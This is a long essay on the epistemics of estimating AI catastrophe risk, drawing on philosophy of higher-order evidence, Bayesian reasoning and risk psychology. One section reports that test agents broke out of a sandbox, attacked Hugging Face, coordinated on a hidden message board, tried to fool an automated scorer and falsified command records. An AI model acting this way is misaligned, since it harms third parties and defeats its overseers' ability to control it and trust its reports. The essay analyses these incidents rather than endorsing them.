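# Distrusting one's own judgement about AI risk: personal experience, motivated reasoning and expertise

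## What is being judged, and why it is hard to test

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people who build or study AI give numerical estimates of that chance, and their estimates differ very widely. Most of them also know some of what shaped their estimate, such as what they read first, whom they work with, how easily they frighten and what they would like to be true. Philosophers, psychologists and forecasting researchers have asked whether knowing this gives someone a good reason to change their estimate. Sometimes it does, though it can be hard to say in which direction.

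Two invented people, Ingrid and Paul, disagree about AI risk. Ingrid puts it at 20% and Paul at 0.2%, a hundred times lower. A credence is how likely a person takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1, so Ingrid's is 0.2 and Paul's is 0.002. Both read the technical papers and use the systems every day. Ingrid met the arguments at nineteen, in a book that frightened her, and nearly everyone she works with shares her worry. Paul spent fifteen years repairing software whose sellers had promised too much, and he has a good part of his savings in shares of companies that make AI chips. These personal histories are not facts about AI, but Ingrid suspects that with another book at nineteen she would now be at 2%, and Paul has a similar suspicion about his savings. What should either of them do about these suspicions?

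Two people who disagree about the strength of a shelf can load it and see whether it holds. It matters a good deal how much of AI risk can be tested in the same way.

### The part that testers can reach

A catastrophe of this size needs several things to go wrong. Somebody has to build AI systems far more capable than today's. Those systems have to act against what people want, or serve somebody who wants to do harm. The people in charge have to fail to stop them, and the damage has to be beyond repair.

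Testers can already work on parts of that by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds, or forbidding it something and seeing whether it complies. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named four outside organisations that will do such work with access to its internal models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment (whether a system does what it should) and monitoring in one of the company's largest training runs. People who guess wrong about questions like these can find out from the results.

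It is hard to test whether a far more capable AI system would cause an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody has built such a system and a positive trial would itself be the catastrophe. Here, a danger is "hard to test" if nobody can measure its probability, through trials or from past frequencies, before people have to decide what to do about it.

Forecasts about AI can easily move from what testers can measure to what they can't. METR recently estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic, another leading developer, were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He extrapolates that less than a year may remain before "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own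 successors, and that if it comes that fast it will likely kill everyone. He hedges these claims, and he may be right, but only the doubling is a measurement. The date is a projection from it, and the prediction that everyone will die rests on an argument about systems that nobody has observed.

### Trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", meaning that they are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

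His first example was a very small dose of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, 150 millirems, close to what regulators then allowed people to receive in a year, raises the rate by half a per cent. Checking that directly would require about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

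Weinberg also discussed reactor accidents. Engineers multiplied the known failure rates of parts along every path to disaster they could think of, and estimated about one catastrophe per reactor in ten million years. Weinberg distrusted this figure because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every path. Testing it was also impractical, since at that rate 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years to produce about one accident.

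He separated two questions about reactor safety, and the same distinction applies well to AI. No expert disputed that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless the operators had further counter-measures. Whether all the rods ever could fail together was trans-scientific, and experts with sound credentials disagreed about it, some calling the event incredible. Ingrid and Paul might likewise agree that a system much more capable than its overseers, with aims that conflict with theirs and no working off switch, would be a disaster, while their estimates of the chance that anyone will ever face one differ a hundredfold.

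People judging AI risk are worse off in one respect than the reactor engineers, who had at least tested the transistors and the control-rod bearings. No one has a tested part of a future AI system whose failure rate is known to carry over. Weinberg also thought science was a poor guide to single events that depend on what many people decide to do, and AI risk depends on the decisions of companies and governments. For that reason the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), refuses to give a probability. He had heard people at AI companies quote their probabilities fatalistically, as if their own choices could not change them. The complaint is fair, but it seems enough to ask anyone who gives a probability to say what they assume people will do, since the number means little without that.

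A correspondent replied to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, that his examples mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters a lot for AI because the border between what science can and cannot answer moves, as it had for radiation. By 1972 engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the old limit, close enough to zero that scientists could agree about the danger. Weinberg thought a scientist's first duty in such disputes was to say where the science stops. He had seen both sides of the dispute over low-level radiation decline to do so, and he remarked that the necessary honesty is difficult for people with a position to maintain.

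### What the incidents of summer 2026 settled

In July 2026, some AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Until recently, this kind of attack was a matter for thought experiments. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model, each working through a task on its own) to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet.

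Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had discovered a shared message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined anyway. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified the record of some of their own commands, always on a small scale.

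That shows that hundreds of mid-2026 AI agents can act together outside their authorised scope without anyone directing them to. An informed sceptic could reasonably have doubted this in June.

It shows much less about what such agents would do elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 calls the actions an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and notes that OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to see the models' true capabilities. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the way the task demands, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also list questions they did not investigate, and these are the ones that matter most for estimating AI risk: whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done graver harm in other circumstances,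 and how training produced the behaviour.

The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026). A company spokesman responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

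The parties read the July attack differently. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" (quoted in the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and took it as evidence about highly capable agents in general. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of rogue machines. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His claims are allegations, and each side has an obvious interest in its reading. The difference matters for the risk estimate, because better test environments would fix most of the problem if carelessness at one company explains most of what happened, but not if the cause lies in capable agents as such.

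Nobody can get a probability of catastrophe by counting either, because no catastrophe of the kind that AI risk refers to has happened so far. Turning eighty incidents into a rate would require the number of runs in which something similar could have happened, and the result would be a rate of unauthorised actions.

### Odds, and how far evidence should move a person

How much, then, should the incidents have changed Ingrid's and Paul's minds? Bayes' rule gives the standard answer, and it is simplest in odds. Odds set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so that 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is one multiplication:

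odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%. A factor of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a factor below 1 lowers it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the incidents were three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a world that is not. Ingrid's odds would go from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%, and Paul's from 1:499 to 3:499, or about 0.6%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet Ingrid's probability would still be about seventy times Paul's. Raising Paul to the 20% where Ingrid began would take evidence about 125 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe, and it is hard to see how a break-out under such odd test conditions could be evidence that strong.

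The Bayes factor of 3 is itself a judgement. Paul may think that agents with impossible tasks and disabled safeguards would cheat just as readily in a world where AI turns out fine, in which case the factor is close to 1 and he should hardly change his view. Ingrid may think that in most safe worlds developers would have got agents to stay in bounds by now. The transcripts can't show which of them is right, because Paul and Ingrid disagree about what safe and unsafe worlds look like to the people living in them. The Bayes factor therefore depends on something that can't be tested. A person who was almost certain that something of the kind would happen also learns little when it does. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his view after METR's finding of a doubled pace, since by his own account he had already made the major ones.

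Forecasters can normally check judgements like these by measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events and about ten of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level. With AI risk, there is only one event to check. Suppose the period that Ingrid and Paul have in mind passes without a catastrophe. Paul gave that outcome 99.8% and Ingrid gave it 80%, so it would favour Paul's estimate by a factor of only about 1.25. A catastrophe would favour Ingrid's by a factor of 100, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

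### History, wishes and learning

Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, for reasons that have little to do with the people making them. The most convincing argument that AI could cause human extinction would be a detailed recipe, and publishing one would add to the danger. A strong enough warning changes what people do and so tends to prevent what it predicts. And any route to disaster that a human can describe is, by definition, one that doesn't need superhuman intelligence. These problems exist whether or not the worry is well founded. As a teenager, Nielsen recoiled from relativity but eventually had to accept it because of the facts. On AI, he sees few people change their minds about anything large unless their friends do, and he thinks many go by "vibe and tribe".

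Because the evidence on AI risk is so inconclusive, other parts of a person's life can have more influence on her estimate. The main ones are her personal history, her wishes, and what she has read and heard, including how she came across it. Each can raise or lower the estimate.

As a boy in the 1980s, Nielsen absorbed his teachers' pessimism, and after reading a book on nuclear war at about fourteen, he thought such a war likely. In his twenties he noticed that many of the direst predictions of his childhood had not come true, and for decades he hoped and believed that worries about AI would not come true either.

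Wijk and colleagues, the Hugging Face investigators, say they knew while drafting that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. That concern favours a mild report. People who investigate AI danger for a living also have something to gain from finding it, which favours a harsh one.

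The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents, which often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators warn that the resulting account may be too charitable about deception, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. They also expect other biases that are "hard to predict". They knew roughly why their impression was off, but not how much to correct it.

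## When the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Ingrid's suspicion about her book and Paul's about his savings are the same argument with different contents. Written out, it goes:

1. Something helped to cause my view.
2. That thing has no connection with whether the view is true.
3. So I should be less confident in the view.

An old objection to arguments like this is that rejecting a claim because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy, since true beliefs can have silly origins. A common form of this is to explain why opponents are wrong before showing that they are, which C. S. Lewis called "Bulverism". Ingrid does this if she dismisses Paul's doubts by pointing to his chip shares, and Paul does it when he remarks that she read a scary book as a teenager.

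The three-step argument has a more modest conclusion, that the person who holds a view should be less sure of it. Ingrid and Paul each apply the argument to themselves.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen had the same worry about his own education. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by the meanings of their words ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

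The philosopher Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses his case to ask when such a discovery should change a person's mind. She calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true, so an irrelevant influence isn't necessarily harmful. Nearly every belief has irrelevant influences, such as parents and teachers, and if each were a reason for doubt, people would have to give up most of what they think. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the two premises alone, and it is hard to say what else is needed.

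### Causes that are also reasons

Some causes of a belief bear on whether it is true. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason to hold it.

Paul spent fifteen years repairing oversold software, which taught him something about how software sellers talk. That experience is relevant to how far he should trust AI companies' claims, but much less relevant to what a system would do if it worked as advertised. His shares are relevant to neither question. Ingrid's book contained arguments, which are the sort of thing that ought to change a reader's mind, but her age and fright when she read it are not.

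The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with good reasons for her belief could ignore the part of its cause that really is irrelevant, and count herself lucky that her upbringing had pushed her towards the truth. Vavova finds this absurd. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt that belief, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

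In Vavova's cleaner test case, you watch a short video in a laboratory, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell you that the video shown to half of the participants contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that since pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have been in the half that saw no cues. An experimenter could in principle be influenced by hidden cues too, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have a 50% chance of having been influenced. For Vavova, the missing addition is evidence like this, which makes your own error probable rather than merely possible.

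### How much reassurance a person needs

Vavova argues that a person must revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. A stricter rule would put the burden of proof on her, so that she must revise the belief to the extent that she lacks good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken.

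The choice between the rules matters a great deal for beliefs about AI risk. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about AI catastrophes, so under the strict rule Ingrid would probably have to abandon her estimate of 20% and Paul his of 0.2%, and it isn't clear what either could replace it with. White distrusts the strict rule because it leads to general scepticism, because nobody can show that their beliefs are reliable without relying on some of those beliefs. He concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to rely on their own reasoning when judging whether that reasoning is reliable. Vavova thinks the milder rule avoids scepticism without allowing this.

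The milder rule still gives Cohen reason to doubt his belief. He thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, leaving aside what their students believed about the distinction. Yet the students' beliefs about it varied with the school, so something besides the arguments was influencing at least one group, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard group rather than his own. Vavova suggests he would have had such a reason if Harvard's leading philosopher had been spellbinding and Oxford's boring, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to pick up their teacher's opinion.

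Ingrid can ask herself the same question. Nearly everyone she works with is worried about AI. Suppose that most of Paul's colleagues are not, and that Ingrid would rate the two groups as equally able and well informed if she set aside their views on AI risk. Then this difference is evidence that people in her group or his are being swayed partly by their colleagues rather than by arguments. She could answer this by finding that Paul's colleagues have never read the technical papers, or that dissenters among them lose their jobs, but not by saying that the case for AI risk is strong, since that is what's in dispute. Likewise, Paul can't explain away her group's views by saying that the case is weak.

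Doubting a belief because of what caused it differs from doubting it because clever people disagree, which raises the separate question of how far to defer to them. If a dictator brainwashed a whole country, nobody there would dissent, but citizens who found out about the brainwashing would still have reason to distrust their beliefs.

Some philosophers think that one body of evidence can justify more than one conclusion, so two jurors can reasonably disagree about the same trial. If so, perhaps Ingrid and Paul are both reasonable, and neither needs to worry that a different life would have led to a different view. Vavova replies that a person can still fall short of her own standards. If Paul believes in hearing both sides, but his savings have made him slow to read the papers that alarm other people, he has fallen short of a standard he accepts.

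Most real cases are less clear than the laboratory one. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning that a belief has an irrelevant cause is a good reason to worry about the belief but not a good enough reason to give it up. He argues that the worry can still be a reason to do something, such as recheck the belief. Ingrid's suspicion about the book is probably a gray case, as long as she can only guess how another book would have affected her.

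### Evidence about the thinker

These cases all involve higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliably someone has judged the evidence rather than about the question itself. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) imagines a hospital doctor who has diagnosed a patient and prescribed a treatment when a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor becomes less confident in the diagnosis until he can recheck his thinking, even though his lack of sleep is not evidence about what is wrong with the patient.

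In another of Christensen's examples, you solve an easy logic puzzle and then learn that your coffee contained a drug. Four people in five are susceptible to it, and they get such puzzles wrong almost every time while feeling quite normal. You happen to be immune, and your answer is correct. But you can't safely infer your immunity from your answer, because you have seen videos of earlier subjects insisting on absurd answers and claiming immunity with just as much conviction. Christensen concludes that you have to "bracket" your original reasons, that is, set them aside at least in part, even though they are good reasons and nothing has refuted them.

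The news about the coffee shouldn't change what a friend thinks about the puzzle, because the friend drank something else. This also explains what is wrong with Bulverism. Ingrid's frightening book may be a reason for her to distrust her reading of the evidence, but it gives Paul no evidence about AI. If she shows him an argument, he can examine it with his own judgement, which the book hasn't affected. Her history matters to him only when he is taking her word for something.

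### From 90% to 60%

Bracketing doesn't settle how far confidence should fall. Suppose Ingrid is 90% sure that a new model will break a certain rule in a test next month. She then learns that people who came to the subject as she did, and were about as sure as she is, have been right on such questions only 60% of the time. Should she lower her confidence to 60%?

Steel (2015) defends the view that Ingrid should match her confidence to what the higher-order evidence indicates, whatever her other evidence. White formulated a version of this view as the "Calibration Rule", under which a person's credence in her conclusion should equal the reliability she could have expected of herself beforehand. Under this rule, Ingrid's odds would fall from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 2.

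The obvious complaint is that this ignores her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* credits White himself with pointing out that the evidence plays no part in setting the final number. Suppose one forecaster studies the model's earlier test results carefully and another misreads them. If they reach the same conclusion and have the same track record, both end at 60%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve, since a person could do the whole job badly, apply the discount and still count as rational. Christensen replies that someone who got every step right is still more rational than someone who got only the last one right.

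Lasonen-Aarnio (2014), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, goes further and denies that higher-order evidence should change the original belief at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument with the example of Aisha, a pilot who works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right half the time. Her gauge readings haven't changed, and if they prove that she has enough fuel, it seems she should believe it, but the risk of hypoxia also seems to require her to suspend judgement.

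A theory that includes both demands must specify which takes priority when they conflict. It could add exceptions to its rules, but Aisha might come to doubt her grasp of the exceptions too. If it ranks the rules, she might doubt her grasp of the ranking. And if it ends in a master rule that holds however much she doubts herself, it could just as well let the simple rule of believing what the gauges prove hold in the same way. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should keep believing she has the fuel, but also believe that she may well have misjudged the gauges.

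These are odd beliefs to hold together. The philosopher Sophie Horowitz points out that a pilot who reasoned this way on many flights could count each of her answers as correct and conclude from that record that altitude never affected her. In later work Lasonen-Aarnio allows that the pilot can be criticised for a different fault, a habit of mind that will serve her badly in the long run. That concession is most of what matters to someone deciding whether to fly on to Hawaii, or what to do about AI.

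Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, take both kinds of evidence into account. Under their principle, "Evidential Calibration", Ingrid should still be 60% confident, because that is how reliable she is, but in whichever answer her evidence actually supports. She should be 60% sure that the model will break the rule if the earlier test results point to that, and 60% sure that it will behave if they point the other way and she misread them. This answers the complaint that her evidence no longer counts, but the principle is hard to follow in practice, because a person who has misread the evidence doesn't know that she has.

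Miriam Schoenfield's work suggests why the two sides talk past each other. Someone who has to leave home at 10:30 should plan to leave at 10:30 if she will carry out the plan perfectly, but at 10 if she always runs late. Similarly, a perfect reasoner would do better to ignore doubts about her own reasoning, since they can only lead her away from the right answer. People who know they reason imperfectly do better with a plan that allows for it, and nobody who estimates AI risk has grounds for thinking her own reasoning is perfect.

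Ingrid can't easily defend staying at 90%, then, but 60% isn't automatically right either. Suppose models break this rule in only one test in ten, and people like her are right 60% of the time, both when the model breaks the rule and when it doesn't. Her prediction is then 1.5 times as likely if the model will break the rule as if it won't (60% against 40%). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, or about 14%. Moving to 60% is right only if both outcomes were equally likely to begin with and Ingrid knows nothing relevant that the others lacked. If she does, she should end up higher.

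There is no success rate for judgements about AI risk to put into the calculation, so Ingrid can only find out how well people like her have judged related questions that have since been settled. She can't test her judgement of how far that record applies to AI risk either.

### Which way the doubt points

If Aisha had concluded that she did *not* have enough fuel, the altitude would have cast just as much doubt on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo with observing that this kind of evidence counts against a belief whatever its content. Ordinary evidence usually counts against a belief but not against its opposite. For example, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, you have less reason to think the wall is red, but no less reason to think it isn't.

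A lack of fear about AI also has causes, so it needs the same examination as fear does. If Paul had bet against the chip makers and his estimate were 20%, his investments would be just as irrelevant to the truth.

Discrediting the cause of a belief also removes support for it without supporting the opposite view. Suppose people under some influence answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Their verdict then has a Bayes factor of 1, and a person who learns that hers was formed this way should return to the confidence she would have had without it. Such a verdict is evidence for the opposite view only if the influence makes people wrong more often than right. The drug in the coffee does this, since four in five of those who take it nearly always get the puzzle wrong. Few people have reason to think their upbringing had that effect.

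Ingrid and Paul may not be able to tell what they would have believed without their influences. Vavova warns that a person can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected her, and sometimes can't correct for it at all. The advice to be less confident is also ambiguous when the belief is a small probability. Paul is 99.8% confident that there will be no catastrophe, so for him, less confidence most naturally means a higher estimate of the risk.

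Suppose Ingrid puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Paul puts it at 0.2%. Each allows a 10% chance that their own judgement on AI risk is worthless, and both accept 5% as the figure to fall back on in that case. A weighted average lowers Ingrid's estimate to 18.5% and raises Paul's to about 0.7%. The same self-doubt hardly changes her estimate but more than triples his, because anyone who gives a figure as extreme as Paul's is claiming to be very reliable. On the same assumptions, somebody 99.8% sure of catastrophe would drop to about 90% sure, and her estimate of the chance of avoiding it would rise nearly fiftyfold.

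This result depends heavily on the fall-back figure. If it were 0.02%, Paul would stay close to 0.2% while Ingrid dropped to 18%. They could easily disagree about the right fall-back figure for the same reasons they disagree about AI risk, so self-doubt alone won't bring their estimates together.

### Doubting the doubt

The judgement that one is biased may itself be biased. Ingrid would be happier with an estimate of 2%, so it is convenient for her to conclude that a book misled her. Paul may have started to question his motives because his friends now think it naive to be calm about AI. If they must check every doubt, including doubts about their own checks, it might seem that neither of them can ever finish.

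Part of the regress is harmless, because Ingrid can arrive at a number without an endless series of corrections. Suppose she thinks the right figure is 10% if the book distorted her view and 20% if it didn't. If she is 70% sure that it did, she should be at 13%. Doubts about her diagnosis only change the 70%, and they can change it in either direction, because the book may have distorted her view more than she suspects.

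Doubt about all of one's reasoning at once is more troublesome, since a person could reach it only by using the reasoning she doubts. Vavova answers that evidence of error counts as evidence only if one takes some other things for granted, so her milder rule applies to local doubts but not to total ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Schechter suggests that limited thinkers may stop checking once they have done what they can. That is sensible, but it would also suit someone who wanted to stop early. As a precaution, Ingrid could decide how much checking is enough before she knows which way the checks will move her.

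Most people who wonder whether they are biased check by looking inward. This is a poor test because impaired reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, as the drugged subjects and the pilot show. The psychologist Emily Pronin's work on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, suggests that people who aren't drugged or short of oxygen have this problem too. A person who searches her thoughts for signs of bias finds reasons that seem good to her, and she may take this as proof that she was fair.

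This is a problem for the milder rule, which requires a person to revise a belief only when she has good reason to think herself mistaken. If she looks for such reasons only by introspection, she will seldom find any. The participants in the pet-therapy experiment learned about the hidden cues from a letter, and could not have discovered them through honest reflection. Ingrid's sense that she corrected for the book's influence long ago is weak evidence that she did. She would learn more by finding other people who read it at nineteen and checking how their predictions about AI turned out.

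## What feelings and personal history can tell you about a danger

Ingrid still feels some of the fright that her book gave her at nineteen, and Paul feels little about AI. Fear often tracks danger, as when a climber feels uneasy about a rope because she has half-noticed that it is fraying, before she can say what is wrong with it. How much weight Ingrid's dread or Paul's calm deserves depends on how well such feelings track dangers like those from AI. Psychologists have some evidence about what influences these feelings.

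*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) uses "affect" to mean a person's sense that something is good or bad, which is quick, automatic and sometimes unconscious. The affect heuristic is judging how risky or useful something is by consulting that feeling instead of working through the evidence. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* draws the same contrast between "risk as feelings", meaning fast, instinctive reactions to danger, and "risk as analysis", meaning logic and scientific deliberation. The economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues used the phrase "risk as feelings" for a stronger claim, that people's feelings about a danger often differ from their considered estimates, and that when they do, behaviour tends to follow the feelings.

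Much of the evidence for the affect heuristic comes from how people rate technologies. The more useful they think a technology is, the safer they think it is. This is odd because nobody puts up with a technology that is both very dangerous and useless, so you might expect riskier technologies to be somewhat more useful.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to show that people judge a thing's risks and benefits from the same feeling about it. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of things like cars and chemical plants, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, where −1 would mean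 that the two always moved in opposite directions. The correlation was more negative under time pressure, as predicted, but the difference was only borderline significant, even on a lenient one-sided test.

Their second experiment is better. Just over 200 students in Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each discussing either risks or benefits but not both. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the passage hadn't described any. Individual responses varied a lot, however. When a passage shifted the rating it was aimed at as intended, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the wrong way 23% of the time.

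In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Passages about high risk lowered the benefit ratings by about one point, and passages about high benefits lowered the risk ratings by about 0.6. But reading that a technology had few benefits didn't make people think it more dangerous, although the theory implies that it should. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. Without relying on feelings, a reader could conclude that if the government supervises an industry so closely, the industry must be worth having.

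We should expect AI's risks and benefits to rise together, because both depend on how capable the systems become. If Paul thinks that AI is oversold, he should expect modest benefits as well as modest dangers, and Ingrid should probably expect both to be large. If Ingrid is sure that AI is deadly but useless, or Paul is sure that it will cure most diseases and could never hurt anybody, a general dislike or liking of AI may be influencing the estimates. Either of them could also hold such a combination of views honestly. Paul might think, for example, that very capable systems will be easy to control. So the combination is a reason to recheck the two estimates separately, but it doesn't prove that either is wrong.

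### Fear and anger

Whether people like or dislike something is a crude measure, since they can dislike it out of fear or anger. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people, much like happy people, gave optimistic estimates and took more chances. They attributed the difference to a sense of certainty and control that comes with anger but not with fear, and that people carry over to unrelated questions.

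After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and other researchers looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 973 Americans. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid, and supported tougher policies. The researchers found the same pattern when they induced anger or fear, which is some evidence that the emotions caused the difference.

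A later replication complicates the finding about anger. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the four original studies with 780 Americans, who reported how prone they were to each emotion and then rated their chances of various good and bad life events. As expected, people more prone to fear were less optimistic (a correlation of −0.39). People more prone to anger were also slightly less optimistic (−0.15). Anger went with more optimism only after Lu and colleagues statistically held fear and happiness constant. This adjustment matters because people prone to anger tend to be prone to fear as well.

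Even after that adjustment, anger raised optimism only about good events. Both angry and fearful people were more pessimistic than others about bad events, which are the closest thing in the study to an AI catastrophe. Hope didn't fit the theory either. It involves little certainty or control, so it should have resembled fear, but hopeful people were more optimistic. Chambers (2024), writing as editor, titled his assessment *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework in explaining links between emotion and decision-making*.

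Lu and colleagues measured temperament but did not repeat the original experiment that induced emotions, so their results can't show whether fear makes people pessimistic or something else, such as a hard life, causes both. Older findings in this field also call for caution. *Credibility of results in emotion science* (2024), a statistical check on two specialist journals, concludes that selective publication and studies too small to detect their effects reliably remain problems.

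If Ingrid is an anxious person, her anxiety probably raises her estimate somewhat. A correlation of 0.39 means that fearfulness is associated with about 15% of the variation in optimism about ordinary life. She can't use it to work out whether to lower her estimate from 20% to 18% or to 5%. The replication gives Paul little reason to think that his irritation with AI companies has made him complacent, even if he has heard that angry people underrate danger.

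### What people have lived through

Ingrid's and Paul's histories may matter more than their moods. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that people who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks, and that people who had lived through high inflation expected more of it. Anyone can look up earlier crashes and inflations, so people seem to give extra weight to what happened during their own lives.

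Personal experience influences experts' judgement too. Malmendier and her colleagues studied members of the committee that sets US interest rates, who have a large staff of economists and all the relevant statistics. Members who had lived through more inflation tended to forecast higher inflation and vote accordingly. This suggests that knowledge and professional duty are not enough to cancel out the influence of personal history.

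The central bankers' experience wasn't irrelevant in Vavova's sense, because years of high inflation are evidence about inflation. If they made a mistake, it was giving those years too much weight, and they could correct it by treating their lifetimes as a few decades of data among many. People who estimate AI risk can't do this, because they have no record that covers more than their own lifetimes. They have only analogies, such as Paul's fifteen years with software that didn't do what its sellers had promised, or the nuclear war that Nielsen expected as a boy, which never came.

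Seeing predictions of disaster fail throughout your life gives you some evidence about the kind of people who make them, but weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. People can only remember dangers that humanity survived, and that would be true even if some of the escapes had been very narrow.

### Aaronson's emotional answer

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces his calm to his personal history. He was then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, including ways to watermark its models' text. Friends who worried about AI were glad he was doing this work, but they kept asking why he didn't seem more sad and defeated.

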